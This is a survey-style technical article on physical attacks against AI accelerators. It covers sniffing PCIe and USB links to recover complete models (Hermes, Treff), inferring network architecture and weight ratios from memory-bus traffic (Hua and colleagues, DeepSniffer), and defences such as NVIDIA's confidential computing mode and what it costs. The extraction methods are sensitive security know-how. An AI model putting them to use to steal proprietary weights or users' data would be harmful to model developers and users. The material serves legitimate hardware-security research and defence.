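# Non-invasive physical attacks on AI accelerators through exposed buses and memory

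## What an attacker can reach without opening a chip

An AI accelerator is a processor built for the arithmetic of neural networks. Examples include the graphics processing units (GPUs) that answer chatbot queries in data centres, Google's tensor processing units (TPUs), and the small chips inside smart cameras and voice assistants. An accelerator exchanges data with other chips, above all memory chips, over wires on a circuit board. Someone with physical access to the machine can measure the signals on those wires, send their own signals down them, or read the memory chips directly, all without opening a chip's package. Security researchers call this a probing attack. In an invasive attack, by contrast, the attacker opens the package to get at the silicon.

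In *Survey of Attacks and Defenses on Edge-Deployed Neural Networks*, Isakov, Gadepally and colleagues (2019) described research on attacking and defending AI accelerators as in its infancy, since companies had only recently begun to sell products that contained them. Much of the work on accelerators borrows from older physical attacks on the memory of ordinary computers.

### The parts of an accelerator board

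The RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell is a workstation graphics card that also runs AI models. Its die, the piece of silicon that does the arithmetic, sits inside a protective package. Some memory is on the die itself, in registers beside the arithmetic units and in caches for recently used data. The card's main memory is outside the package, in separate chips of DRAM (the ordinary working memory of a computer). NVIDIA's white paper on the card lists 96 GB of a fast type called GDDR7. The DRAM connects to the die through a 512-bit memory bus, a set of wires that carries data, addresses and commands between chips.

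The card plugs into a host computer through PCIe, the standard link between a host processor and a GPU. The host has its own DRAM, which in a server usually comes on removable modules. To start a model, the host typically reads it from disk into this DRAM and sends it over PCIe to the card's memory, and the die then fetches the pieces it needs over the card's memory bus. Before the accelerator computes anything, the model has therefore travelled over the host's memory wires, the PCIe link and the card's memory wires, all of which run outside the chips.

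An edge device, such as a camera that runs a model itself instead of sending data to a data centre, may have a single small board with low-power DRAM. Large data-centre GPUs use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is DRAM stacked inside the accelerator's own package. An attacker can't easily reach the memory bus on these cards, but can still reach PCIe and the host's memory.

### Why the weights have to leave the chip

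A neural network's weights are the numbers it acquired in training, and they are most of what a developer has to sell. They are also far too big to stay on the die. Take a model with 8 billion weights, which is small by current standards. At 16-bit precision, the usual format for published models according to NVIDIA's white paper, each weight takes 2 bytes:

8,000,000,000 × 2 bytes = 16,000,000,000 bytes, or 16 GB.

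The RTX PRO 6000 has 128 MB of second-level cache, the largest memory on its die. With the first-level caches and registers of all 188 processing blocks, the total is roughly 200 MB, enough for about one eightieth of the model. Even compressed to 4 bits each, the weights take up 4 GB, about twenty times that total.

Newer chips do not change this, because their caches are still tiny compared with their memory, and models have grown too. Chips and Cheese's *Nvidia's B200* lists the second-level cache in NVIDIA's data-centre GPUs as 40 MB in the A100, 50 MB in the H100 and 126 MB in the B200. NVIDIA's *Tuning CUDA Applications for Blackwell GPU Architecture* lists up to 180 GB of HBM for the B200, and NVIDIA says the Rubin GPU that follows it has up to 288 GB.

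The chip reads the weights from DRAM repeatedly. A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and an ordinary model uses all its weights for each token. The die cannot hold them all, so it fetches them again each time. The RTX PRO 6000 can move 1,792 GB per second from its memory, so a 16 GB model can cross the memory bus in about 9 milliseconds, or up to 112 times per second. Real systems reduce the fetching per token by serving several users with one pass, and some models use only part of their weights for each token. Intermediate results, which one layer of the network passes to the next, also go to DRAM when they do not fit on the die.

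PCIe is much slower than the accelerator's own memory. For Rubin, NVIDIA quotes up to 256 GB per second over PCIe and 22,000 GB per second from HBM, so there is good reason to copy a model into the accelerator's memory once and leave it there, if it fits. An attacker listening on PCIe may therefore have to be listening when the model loads, whereas one listening on an exposed memory bus can start at almost any point while the model runs.

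An attacker targeting a cryptographic chip usually wants a key of 128 or 256 bits. A 16 GB model is a billion times larger than a 128-bit key, so a method that leaks a few bits at a time, such as watching the chip's power consumption, would take far longer to recover the whole model. *Secure Machine Learning Hardware* (Lee, Ashok and colleagues, 2024) gives this as one reason why many attacks on accelerators aim for the model's architecture (the number, type and size of its layers) rather than every weight. An attacker reading an unencrypted bus avoids this limit because the bus carries the weights themselves at full speed.

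### What one memory transaction reveals

Each time a processor accesses DRAM, the address wires carry the location, a command marks the request as a read or a write, and the data wires carry the contents. An observer can time the request with their own clock.

In *An Off-Chip Attack on Hardware Enclaves via the Memory Bus*, Lee, Jung and colleagues (2019) recorded memory bus traffic on a working Intel machine, in an attack they named Membuster. They used an interposer, a small board that sits between a memory module and its socket. After processing, each log entry showed the time of an access, whether it was a read or a write, and its position in the DRAM. Memory chips store data in banks of rows and columns, so each position has several coordinates, and the attackers had to work out how the processor's addresses map onto them.

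Each entry in that log covered one cache line, the 64-byte block that the processor fetches as a unit. If an accelerator moved its weights in blocks of the same size, one pass through the 16 GB model would produce 250 million transactions. An attacker can learn little from a single transaction but more from a long run of them, because neural networks process their layers in a fixed order and the pattern of reads and writes follows the layers.

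Encrypting the data does not hide the addresses the processor requests. The machine in the Membuster experiment encrypted the contents of protected memory but sent addresses in the clear, because ordinary DRAM cannot decrypt an address to find the right row. The cache does hide some traffic, since the processor sends no request over the bus for data it already has on the die. The Membuster attackers had to work hard to force requests onto the bus because their target programs, a spelling checker and a database, reused much of their data. Neural networks are easier targets. Isakov and colleagues point out that they are typically larger than a modern processor's last-level cache, so requests reach the bus without the attacker's intervention.

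### Degrees of access

Isakov and colleagues sort attacks on edge devices into five levels by how close the attacker has to get, with probing near one end. They leave out attacks made during training.

| Level | What the attacker has | An example from the survey |
|---|---|---|
| Queries | The device's or service's normal inputs and outputs | Training a copy of the model on its answers |
| Software side channels | The above, plus incidental signs such as response time | Estimating the size of a network's calculations from cache activity |
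| Physical side channels | Proximity to the device, to measure power use or radio emissions | Reconstructing an input image from the power drawn by the first layer |
| Board probing | The exposed wires and memory chips | Recording a model as it loads onto the chip |
| Invasive attacks | The inside of a chip | Flipping bits with a laser after removing the packaging |

By their definition, a probing attacker can measure any exposed wire and also put signals onto it. They also assume that probing leaves no evidence of tampering, whereas invasive attacks are often destructive, need costly equipment and may use up several devices before one succeeds. That assumption may not always hold, because anyone who opens the case and knows what to look for can see an interposer that is still in its socket.

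The levels overlap in places. The survey classifies one attack that uses memory access traces as a physical side-channel attack, although someone probing the bus could obtain the same traces. It also places methods for reading DRAM after a power cut in both the probing and invasive categories.

The 2024 review by Lee and colleagues instead groups attacks by which parts of the hardware the defender can still trust. In one group, the accelerator chip is trustworthy and the attacker can reach only the DRAM, bus and peripherals outside it. Another group covers attacks on the chip's own structures. The remaining group consists of hardware trojans, malicious circuits that someone inserts during design or manufacturing, so the chip was never trustworthy.

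Isakov and colleagues divide attacks by the attacker's reach, while Lee and colleagues divide them by whether the target is on or off the chip. The off-chip group therefore includes attacks that involve no probing, such as Rowhammer, in which software flips bits in DRAM by repeatedly reading neighbouring rows, without physical access. The on-chip group includes non-invasive attacks, such as measuring a chip's power consumption from outside a closed package. In a probing attack, the target lies outside the chip and the attacker reaches it physically.

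Banerjee, Sahu and colleagues (2024) use a coarser scheme in *SoK*, a survey of attacks on systems that combine several AI models. Its four levels are remote software access, privileged software access, digital hardware access (such as reading a machine's performance counters) and physical hardware access. The last level includes everything from copying memory to using a debugging port. The scheme is enough for deciding whether to worry about physical attackers at all, but it does not distinguish an attacker with an interposer from one with a laser and a laboratory.

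### What the attacker is after

Isakov and colleagues list four goals an attacker may have. The first is to steal the model, either to sell or use it or as a step towards another attack. Having a copy of the network makes it much easier to craft inputs that fool it, and the copy may also reveal facts about its training data. The second goal is to violate users' privacy by obtaining voice commands, medical recordings or other data they feed to the device. The third is to break the model's integrity, so that the device keeps running but gives wrong answers. The fourth is denial of service, for example stopping a smart camera from classifying what it sees so that it never raises an alarm.

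An attacker who can drive the wires of a bus can delay any accelerator with fake requests, even one that encrypts its memory. The survey notes this in its discussion of probing, but elsewhere it states that denial-of-service attacks apply only to networks whose running time depends on the input, since an ordinary feed-forward network does the same work for every input. That limit is reasonable for an attacker who can only send queries.

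### Who holds the machine

The need for physical access rules out remote attackers, but many people have that access for legitimate reasons. Banerjee and colleagues treat it as common in edge deployments, where a sensitive model runs on hardware owned by someone its developer has no reason to trust. A company that licenses a model and runs it on its own servers has similar access, usually to a more valuable model. Membuster likewise counts end users among its possible attackers, specifically those who want to extract proprietary data from a protected area on their own computer.

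In a data centre, the operator rather than the customer has physical possession of the machine. Membuster, by Lee and colleagues, lists cloud employees and an institution's IT administrators as possible attackers. KU Leuven's 2025 announcement of Battering RAM, an interposer attack its researchers developed with the University of Birmingham, adds maintenance staff and large-scale government surveillance. SecurityWeek's report on the same attack also mentions law enforcement and tampering with memory modules during manufacture or shipping, and says the researchers consider brief access to the machine enough.

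These people have different opportunities and motives. The owner of a camera can restart it at will, choose its inputs, spend a month on the attack and replace the camera if it breaks. A technician has to work around colleagues and a customer's running workload. Someone in the supply chain handles the hardware before it holds a model, so they would have to leave something behind in it. A device's owner already has its input data and is more likely to want the model, while an insider at a cloud provider might want the data or the model.

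### The terms of protection

If an accelerator encrypts everything it sends to DRAM and keeps the key on the die, a thief who copies the memory gets only ciphertext, which is unreadable without the key. But encryption alone does not hide when the accelerator reads memory or which locations it reads, and it does not stop an attacker from overwriting the ciphertext.

Integrity is the assurance that nobody has altered the data. The usual method is to store a short cryptographic check value with each block and test it when the block is read back from memory. If an attacker has flipped even one bit, the check fails.

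Freshness is the assurance that data read from memory is the latest version written. An integrity check can miss an old copy if the check value depends only on the data and its address. Suppose a developer updates a model's weights to correct a fault, and an attacker has kept the old weights and their check values. The attacker can put both back, which restores the fault and still passes the check. To detect the swap, the accelerator also has to track which version of each block is the latest.

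A trusted execution environment (TEE), or enclave, is hardware isolation meant to protect a workload from the machine's own operator. Intel's SGX, which the Membuster attack targeted, trusts only the processor package and the protected program, and treats the operating system, the DRAM and every attached device as potentially hostile. According to *TEE.fail*, a later attack on newer TEEs from Intel, AMD and NVIDIA, these aim to cover whole virtual machines or GPUs. How far that protection should extend to someone with a probe is disputed. Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) argues that physical access is "exactly the threat model secure enclaves are supposed to secure against".

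Attestation lets a remote customer check that a machine is running a genuine TEE. The machine signs a report of its hardware and software with a key that only genuine hardware should have. The customer checks the signature before sending any weights or private data. An attacker who extracts the key can sign a report for a machine with no protection, and the customer's check will still pass.

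## Reading a whole model from the link between processor and GPU

A company may sell its model inside a finished machine, which the customer keeps on its own premises and uses for a licence fee. In *Hermes Attack*, Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2020) studied what such a customer could steal. They put a typical fee at about a million dollars a year, which gives the customer a reason to copy the model and stop paying. They assumed that the developer had protected the host computer with measures such as secure boot, disk encryption and an SGX enclave, and that nobody else shared the GPU. But the PCIe link between the host and the GPU carried plaintext, and the customer could attach a recording device to it.

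Zhu and colleagues presented the work at the USENIX Security conference in August 2021 as the first attack to recover a complete neural network from a machine whose software they could not inspect. Earlier attacks had recovered a network's architecture, or some of its settings or weights, but never the whole network.

### From packets back to layers

Some commands from the host move data, including the weights, into the GPU's memory. Others launch a kernel, a small program that runs on the GPU and does the arithmetic for a layer or part of one. Everything an attacker needs therefore crosses the link, but three obstacles made the traffic hard to read.

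The first obstacle was that NVIDIA does not document the format of these commands or publish the source code of CUDA, the software through which programs use its GPUs. The researchers therefore worked out the format beforehand on their own machines and models. They sent data and launched kernels of their choosing, then looked for both in the recorded traffic. This showed them what a command looks like and where its type, size and destination appear.

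Another obstacle was that the traffic does not include each layer's type, such as convolution (which slides a small filter across an image) or pooling (which shrinks the result), because the GPU does not need it. But the host must send the GPU each kernel's program code, and different types of layer use different kernels. Most kernels come from NVIDIA's standard libraries, so the code changes little from one model to the next. The researchers ran networks they already knew, used NVIDIA's profiling tool to match kernels to layers, and built a lookup table. They also noted where each launch command holds the layer's settings, such as filter size.

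Most of the captured packets were noise. Classifying one image with a small digit-recognition model produced 1,077,756 packets on one of the GPUs, even after some filtering, and only about 20,000 were useful. Across the experiments, the useful share was 1–2%. Much of the rest came from starting up the GPU and synchronizing it with the host. The replies also arrived out of order, because PCIe allows a device to answer several requests in any order. But the requests were sent in order, and each reply carries a tag that matches it to its request, so the researchers could sort the replies by their requests. To separate one command's data from the surrounding noise, they followed consecutive memory addresses, allowing for some gaps, until they had the number of bytes specified in the command.

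With the traffic in order, they rebuilt the network as a graph, joining two kernels wherever one read what the other had written. They then traced each layer's weights back to the command that had delivered them. This took some care, because the GPU often copied weights to a new address before using them and sometimes reused an old address for different data. For very large blocks of weights the command did not even state a size, but the researchers could work it out from the shape of the layer. A convolution with a 3 × 3 filter, 64 input channels and 128 output channels, for example, has

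3 × 3 × 64 × 128 = 73,728 weights,

plus 128 biases, which are constants that the layer adds to its outputs.

### What the copies could do

The researchers tried the attack on three NVIDIA graphics cards, the GeForce GT 730, GTX 1080 Ti and RTX 2080 Ti. They used three publicly available image classifiers but treated them as unknown during the attack. They rebuilt each model from a recording made while the machine classified a single image.

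| Model | Layers | Weights and biases | Accuracy of original | Accuracy of copies | Time to rebuild |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 8 | 544,522 | 98.25% | 98.25% | 5–11 minutes |
| VGG16 (small photographs) | 60 | 15,001,418 | 93.59% | 93.59% | 11–17 minutes |
| ResNet-20 (small photographs) | 72 | 274,442 | 91.45% | 91.45% | 6–10 minutes |

The accuracy figures come from 10,000 test images per model, and the copies made on all three cards were as accurate as the originals. The attackers also read the weights off the link as plain numbers instead of estimating them. This is stronger evidence that the models are the same than equal accuracy, since two different models could make the same number of mistakes on different images. The copies lacked dropout layers, but this doesn't affect their answers because those layers only act during training, when they switch off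 parts of a network at random.

The times in the table cover the processing of a finished recording but not the earlier reverse engineering, which was by far the harder part. However, an attacker can reuse the resulting lookup table against other models on the same kind of GPU and software.

The models were also small, even for 2020. The recorder had 8 GB of memory, half for each direction of traffic. A larger version of VGG16, at about 500 MB, generated slightly more than 4 GB of traffic towards the GPU because PCIe and the GPU add a lot of data. Zhu and colleagues suggested using a recorder with more memory, or capturing a different part of the model on each of several runs and joining the parts.

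### The same weakness over USB

Many small devices have no PCIe graphics card. Intel suggests its Neural Compute Stick 2, an accelerator that plugs into a USB port, for smart cameras, drones and smart-home products. In a 2021 master's thesis at the University of Lübeck, *Side-Channel Attacks against Neural Network Hardware Accelerators*, Treff recovered a model by recording the USB traffic between the stick and its host.

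This attack was easier than Hermes. Intel's software converts the model into one file and sends it to the stick in a single burst, before the device has classified anything. The attacker only has to record that transfer, and someone who owns the device can trigger it by restarting the stick. The file lists the network's operations in order, with the type of each and the location of its weights. Intel had not documented the format, but part of its software was open source, and Treff worked out the rest from the recorded data.

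The test model was another classifier of handwritten digits. On 10,000 test images, the original scored 99.26% and the copy 99.27%. Over those images and the 60,000 from the training set, the two disagreed once, on a badly written 9. The original gave 4 a probability of 49.95% and 9 a probability of 48.41%, while the copy gave 9 a slightly higher probability than 4. Treff attributed the difference to rounding, since the stick calculates with 16-bit numbers.

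The method worked for "selected, smaller networks", and Treff did not try it on models with custom layers. For comparison, Treff also measured the stick's power consumption during a single classification. This showed the order of the layers and their rough sizes, but Treff could not recover any weights this way.

### Larger models and newer software

The biggest network in the Hermes experiments had 15 million weights. A language model with 8 billion weights is more than 500 times as large, and the software that runs it uses the link differently.

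Jain, Go and Mahajan (2026) confirm in *CloakLM* that current serving software loads the weights only once, at start-up. They measured PCIe traffic that peaked at 6 GB per second during loading, on a link that can carry 32 GB per second, and was low afterwards. An attacker who starts recording after loading may get users' prompts and the model's answers, but not the weights, unless they can force a restart.

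The order of the layers is also harder to see. Hermes relied on the host launching kernels one after another, but serving software now uses CUDA Graphs, which record a sequence of kernels once and then replay it with a single command. Jain and colleagues conclude that an observer can learn very little about layer order from this traffic, though that may be too optimistic. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) reports that vLLM, a program for serving language models, splits its graph at every attention layer and still submits about 185 commands for each step of text generation. The software also has to record the graph early on, when an attacker who wants the weights would probably be listening anyway. The attacker may not even need to observe the order. Jain and colleagues assume in their own tests that the attacker already knows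 the architecture, since earlier research has shown several ways to infer it.

A large model may also exceed the recorder's memory. A 16 GB model is four times what the Hermes recorder could hold in one direction, before counting any overhead. Zhu and colleagues mentioned a recorder with 64 GB, which might be enough for that model but not for the largest ones. Asad and Grunseid ran a model with 397 billion weights, or roughly 400 GB at 8 bits each, on eight GPUs. To steal it, an attacker would probably have to record the traffic of all eight GPUs, at 50 GB or more each, which would take a lot of equipment but no new method.

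Decoding the traffic would also take new work. The settings were at different positions in the launch commands even among the three cards that Zhu and colleagues tested, so an attacker would need a new lookup table for current GPUs and drivers. Serving software also merges some operations that used to run as separate kernels, which makes it harder to match kernels to layers. Zhu and colleagues expected that repeating their preparation would be enough for a new platform. They may well be right, because the weights still cross an unencrypted link as plain numbers. The preparation should also be a little easier now that NVIDIA has published the source code of part of its driver, though not of CUDA.

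Jain and colleagues tried to repeat the attack without the recording hardware. They logged every transfer from inside the software and used the log to generate the packets that a recorder would have captured. With no defence in place, they again recovered a convolutional network, a type commonly used for images, without loss. Because they worked from the software's own log, their test provides little evidence about whether an outsider could decode a current driver's command formats. Neither they nor Zhu and colleagues extracted a language model's weights from a physical link.

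CloakLM is a software defence for machines whose link is unencrypted. It loads the layers in random order and fills the link with meaningless traffic. The weights still cross in plaintext, so a patient attacker could in principle pick them out and put the layers back in order. Jain and colleagues say they aim to make theft harder rather than impossible. Zhu and colleagues had the same reservation about obfuscation. They listed encryption as the first possible defence, but noted that ordinary GPUs of the time had no hardware for it.

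### Encrypting the link

NVIDIA added that hardware to its data-centre GPUs with the Hopper generation, whose main product is the H100. The hardware is part of GPU confidential computing, NVIDIA's TEE mode for GPUs. The mode requires a confidential virtual machine on the host. The processor uses Intel's TDX or AMD's SEV to encrypt the virtual machine's memory and prevent the operator from accessing it.

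The processor does not let the GPU read this private memory either, so data has to take an indirect route, which Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025) traced on an H100 in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*. To send weights to the GPU, software in the confidential virtual machine encrypts them inside its private memory. It then copies the ciphertext to a staging buffer (also called a bounce buffer), an area of ordinary memory that both the virtual machine and the GPU can reach. The GPU fetches the ciphertext over PCIe, checks that nobody has altered it, and decrypts it into a protected region of its own memory, where the data stays in plaintext. The GPU encrypts results and sends them back the same way.

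An attacker who records the link or reads the staging buffer gets only ciphertext. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025), a study of the practical overhead of TEEs, reports that kernels and commands are encrypted along with the data. The attacker therefore cannot see the kernel code needed to use the Hermes lookup table.

The virtual machine's driver and the GPU agree on a shared secret at start-up, after which the customer can use attestation to check that the GPU is genuine. The driver and GPU derive separate keys from this secret for different jobs and for each direction of travel. The H100's copy engines, the units that move data in and out of its memory, have 32 keys between them. Each channel keeps a counter that changes with every message and is used in the encryption. If an attacker records a message and plays it back later, the counter no longer matches and the check fails. Because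 the counter changes, the same kernel produces different ciphertext each time, and an attacker can't recognise it from an earlier recording.

Gu and colleagues found that some information still gets out through the commands that the driver exchanges with the GPU's control processor. The software encrypts the commands' contents but leaves most of the accompanying metadata in plaintext. An attacker could use the metadata to follow the progress of calls, and might repeat, reorder or drop some of them by changing it. Large transfers through this processor also took noticeably longer than small ones, which might reveal their size. Neither the metadata nor the timing exposes a model's weights.

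Gu and colleagues could not check the route that ordinary CUDA programs use, because the software is closed. A program would normally load its weights by this route. A measurement by Asad and Grunseid on NVIDIA's newer B200 partly fills the gap. They moved 8.25 GiB from the GPU to the host and saw 8.44 GiB go through the host's decryption software, so the GPU must have encrypted most of the data. However, they were studying speed and did not aim to audit security.

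### What encryption costs

Confidential mode makes copying data to the GPU much slower. In one of Asad and Grunseid's comparisons, the B200 received 3.5 GB per second in confidential mode and 51.6 GB per second without it. At those speeds, a 16 GB model takes about 4.6 seconds to load instead of 0.3. In other tests they reached about 10 GB per second, limited by the single processor core that handles encryption for each GPU. At either speed, the delay hardly matters for a server that loads its model once and runs it for weeks.

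A small delay on every command matters more. Submitting one to the GPU took about 12 microseconds longer in confidential mode. For the 185 commands that vLLM submits at each step, this adds up to

185 × 12 microseconds ≈ 2.2 milliseconds.

The measured difference was close to that. With a model of 9 billion weights, a step took 6.79 milliseconds instead of 4.51, and the server produced a third less text. The remedy is to submit fewer commands. In a synthetic test that sent each command separately, confidential mode made a step 2.41 times as long. When Asad and Grunseid bundled the whole step into one CUDA graph, that ratio fell to 1.04.

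They report a throughput loss of 1–3% when running a language model on well-configured software and 30–40% on standard software. For training on eight GPUs, the loss was 10–13%, nearly all of it from encrypting the traffic between the GPUs. Both work for Confidential.ai, which presumably wants low figures, but they report the bad configurations as well as the good ones.

Results for the H100 vary too. *Confidential LLM Inference* reports a 4.4–7.5% loss of speed for a model with 7 billion weights on a machine rented from Microsoft's Azure cloud. The loss shrank as the server handled more requests at once or longer inputs, because the GPU then spent more of its time calculating. Wang, Waqas and Smith (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX*, found a larger loss on Google's cloud. Without confidential mode, their server produced 17.7% more text with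 a 7-billion-weight model and 21.1% more with a 30-billion-weight model, which means confidential mode reduced speed by about 15% and 17%. With confidential mode on, users also waited 21.8% and 27.8% longer for the first word of an answer.

Asad and Grunseid's findings suggest that badly matched serving software could explain much of the difference between these studies, but Wang and colleagues did not measure where the time went. They advise operators to reserve 15–25% extra capacity at first and then test with their own workload.

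Hardware may eventually remove part of the overhead. The TDISP standard lets a GPU exchange data directly with a confidential virtual machine over a hardware-encrypted link, without staging buffers. It was not yet available on the B200 system that Asad and Grunseid tested in 2026.

### Machines that go without

The three cards in the Hermes experiments are older than Hopper and have no confidential mode. In 2025, *Confidential LLM Inference* listed only the H100 and B100 as supported. This excluded the A100, an older data-centre GPU that companies still use to save money, and any GPU partitioned among several users. Only Azure and Google offered confidential H100s in production then. The B200 results show that support has since widened, but an operator with older cards would have to replace them to get a confidential mode.

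Operators with suitable hardware do not always turn the mode on. Jain and colleagues state that most inference runs without it, and attribute this to an added delay of about 10–20%. They give no count of deployments and are proposing an alternative, so their claim is best treated as an informed impression.

Another reason to leave confidential mode off is that it complicates running a model across several GPUs or machines. The H100 does not encrypt its direct links to other GPUs, so in confidential mode the GPUs have to communicate through the host, which is slow for a model too big for one GPU. Blackwell GPUs such as the B200 do encrypt those links, but confidential mode still stops a B200 from exchanging data directly with a network card, which makes it harder to spread a model over several machines. Protecting the whole workload also requires the mode on every machine in the cluster, since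 any machine without it exposes the part of the work it handles.

A developer who sells a model inside a machine can choose a GPU that supports encryption and prevent the model from running without it. Makers of small edge devices have fewer options. Treff studied defences for accelerators like the Neural Compute Stick and found that techniques such as homomorphic encryption, which calculates on data without decrypting it, were still too slow or too demanding for very low-power hardware.

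## Inferring a model's structure from encrypted memory traffic

Encrypting an accelerator's memory hides the weights, but an attacker on the bus can still see the address, type and timing of each request. Hua, Zhang and Suh (2018) showed in *Reverse Engineering Convolutional Neural Networks Through Side-Channel Information Leaks* that this information is enough to work out most of a network's architecture on a simple accelerator. They assumed that the attacker could also choose the inputs, as the owner of a device usually can.

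A model's architecture is less valuable to an attacker than its weights, but it helps them copy the model. They can build an untrained network with the same architecture, send the victim model many inputs, and train their network on the outputs until it is about as accurate as the victim.

### Where one layer ends and the next begins

In a convolutional network, each layer reads a grid of numbers called a feature map, combines it with the layer's weights, and writes a new feature map for the next layer to read. *Securing Deep Learning Hardware* (Mohammadi, Hashemi and Mohammadi, 2025) explains how Hua and colleagues used this pattern to find the boundaries between layers. A new layer has begun when the accelerator starts reading from addresses it has just finished writing to.

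The attacker can use the same pattern to tell weights, inputs and outputs apart. The accelerator only reads the weights. It mostly writes the output during the layer that produces it, and reads the input at the start of a layer. Each type occupies its own contiguous stretch of memory, so the attacker can estimate its size from the range of addresses. Shortcuts between distant layers are also visible, because the accelerator reads data it wrote several layers earlier.

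### From sizes to a layer's shape

Suppose a convolutional layer takes a square input of H × H positions with C channels (a colour image has three). It applies K filters, each R × R positions in size, and produces an output of P × P positions with K channels. Then:

input values = H² × C

weights = R² × C × K

output values = P² × K

P = (H + 2p − R) / s + 1, rounded down

Here s is the stride, the number of positions the filter moves at each step, and p is the padding, the number of rows of zeros added at each edge.

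In a simplified example, a layer has 3 input channels, one-byte values and no biases. The trace shows 3,072 bytes of input, 1,728 bytes of weights and 65,536 bytes of output. If the image is H × H, then H² = 3,072 / 3 = 1,024, so the image is 32 × 32. If the layer has K output channels and R × R filters, then R² × K = 1,728 / 3 = 576. Only eight filter sizes give a whole number of output channels. A 5 × 5 filter, for example, would need 23.04 channels.

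| Filter | Output channels (576 / R²) | Positions per channel (65,536 / K) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 × 1 | 576 | 113.8 | Not a whole number |
| 2 × 2 | 144 | 455.1 | Not a whole number |
| 3 × 3 | 64 | 1,024 = 32 × 32 | Fits |
| 4 × 4 | 36 | 1,820.4 | Not a whole number |
| 6 × 6 | 16 | 4,096 = 64 × 64 | Too large; the limit is 37 × 37 |
| 8 × 8 | 9 | 7,281.8 | Not a whole number |
| 12 × 12 | 4 | 16,384 = 128 × 128 | Too large; the limit is 43 × 43 |
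| 24 × 24 | 1 | 65,536 = 256 × 256 | Too large; the limit is 55 × 55 |

The equation for P sets the limits. Padding wider than R − 1 would make the filter process only zeros at the edges, so the largest sensible output at stride 1 is 32 + 2(R − 1) − R + 1 = 31 + R positions wide. The layer therefore has 64 filters of 3 × 3, with stride 1 and padding 1.

Real layers are often harder to pin down because many accelerators apply pooling before they write the output, so the bus carries only the smaller result. The second layer of AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, has 96 input channels, 614,400 weights and 43,264 output values after pooling. Two quite different layers match these numbers:

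5² × 96 × 256 = 614,400 weights and 13² × 256 = 43,264 outputs

10² × 96 × 64 = 614,400 weights and 26² × 64 = 43,264 outputs

The first candidate is the real layer, in which pooling shrinks a 27 × 27 output to 13 × 13. The second has no pooling. Hua and colleagues also ruled out some candidates using the time each layer took, which depends on the number of multiplications. That doesn't help much here, since the number of multiplications differs by less than 8% between the two.

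The attack narrowed the full AlexNet network to 24 possible structures. After training, their accuracy ranged from 46.5% to 58.8%, and seven came within two percentage points of the best. A thief who wants a working classifier may therefore not need to identify the original structure. For SqueezeNet, a smaller network built from repeated modules, treating each module separately left too many combinations to test without heavy computation. Assuming that all the modules were alike cut the number to nine.

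Weerasena and Mishra (2023), in *Revealing CNN Architectures via Side-Channel Analysis in Dataflow-based Inference Accelerators*, narrowed the possible structures of AlexNet to one, which was correct. They studied edge accelerators in which the arithmetic units pass values directly to their neighbours, and they counted reads between those units and an on-chip buffer. For AlexNet's second layer, they used the counts in one design to work out that the output was 27 positions wide before pooling, and how many new inputs the chip fetched as the filter moved, which gives the stride. A 10 × 10 filter would then need 17.5 rows of padding, which rules it out and leaves only the 5 × 5 filter.

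The method also found the exact structure of three other networks, including the 28-layer YOLOv2. But an attacker could not obtain these counts by probing a circuit board. Weerasena and Mishra suggest collecting them through a hidden circuit added during design or manufacture, microscopic probes on the chip's internal wires, or compromised firmware. In their hardware tests, they built the counting circuits into the accelerator. An attacker limited to the external memory bus would still be left with the 24 candidates.

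### What skipped zeros give away

Many networks follow each convolution with a function called ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The resulting feature maps contain so many zeros that some accelerators save bandwidth by writing only the nonzero values to memory. The number of writes therefore depends on the data, and Hua and colleagues used this to learn about the weights.

Suppose the attacker supplies an image in which every value is zero except one pixel, x. For an output that this pixel reaches through a weight w, with bias b, the value before ReLU is

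w × x + b.

The accelerator writes the output only if w × x + b is positive, where w is the weight, x is the input and b is the bias. The attacker varies x to find the value at which the write appears or disappears, halving the search range with each try. At that value, w × x + b = 0, so w / b = −1 / x. If the change happens at x = 4, the weight is minus one quarter of the bias.

Repeating this for other weights gives their ratios to the bias but not the weights themselves. If the layer in the earlier example had biases, each output channel would have 27 weights and one bias. An attacker who knew all the ratios could express the 1,728 unknown weights in terms of 64 unknown biases.

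The attack works only on an accelerator that skips zeros as it runs, because one that writes every zero does not leak information this way. The attacker must be able to set inputs precisely, and the bias must be non-zero. The switching point must also fall within the range of inputs that the device accepts. If the weight and bias have the same sign, the switching point is negative, which is out of range if the device takes only ordinary pixel values.

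Skipping zeros also disrupts the size equations, because the amount of traffic no longer matches the size of the feature map. *NeuroPlug* (Shrivastava and Sarangi, 2024) describes an attack called HuffDuff that works despite this. It uses inputs with a single 1 among zeros, and the number of non-zero outputs reveals the filter size. For example, one pixel can affect up to 9 positions per channel through a 3 × 3 filter and up to 25 through a 5 × 5 filter. *SparseLock* (2023) points out that encrypting the weights does not help, because the number of non-zero outputs stays the same.

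### Recognising layers on a GPU

A GPU's memory traffic is much messier, so an attacker may struggle even to count the network's layers. According to *Neural Network Model Extraction Attacks in Edge Devices* (2019), a single convolution can become more than 10 GPU kernels, and a typical network produces between 65 and 1,500 kernels. Caches hide part of the traffic, and the GPU remaps addresses before they reach memory.

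*DeepSniffer* (Hu, Liang and colleagues, 2020) treats the problem as a form of speech recognition, translating a sequence of GPU kernels into layers much as sounds are turned into words. The attacker watches the GPU's memory bus and PCIe link but sees only addresses on the memory bus, so encrypting the data makes no difference. For each kernel, the attacker records how long it ran, how much it read and wrote, the ratio of its input to its output, and how far back in the sequence its input came from. A neural network then predicts the layers from these measurements. The researchers trained it on 80% of the 8,500 random networks they generated.

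Context matters because some layers rarely follow others. Without it, the researchers misidentified about 30% of kernels on average, and more than half in deeper networks. With it, the error rate was 4.0% for ResNet-34, 6.8% for ResNet-152 and 14.4% for NASNet, a large, heavily branched network. This rate is the number of layers the attacker would have to insert, delete or replace to correct the predicted sequence, divided by the true sequence's length.

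To find the connections between layers, Hu and colleagues looked for layers that read addresses written by earlier ones. This required only part of the trace, so caching was less of a problem. They estimated feature map sizes mainly from the ReLU layers, whose reads missed the cache more than 98% of the time. They picked filter sizes and channel counts at random from the values that fitted, without determining the exact ones.

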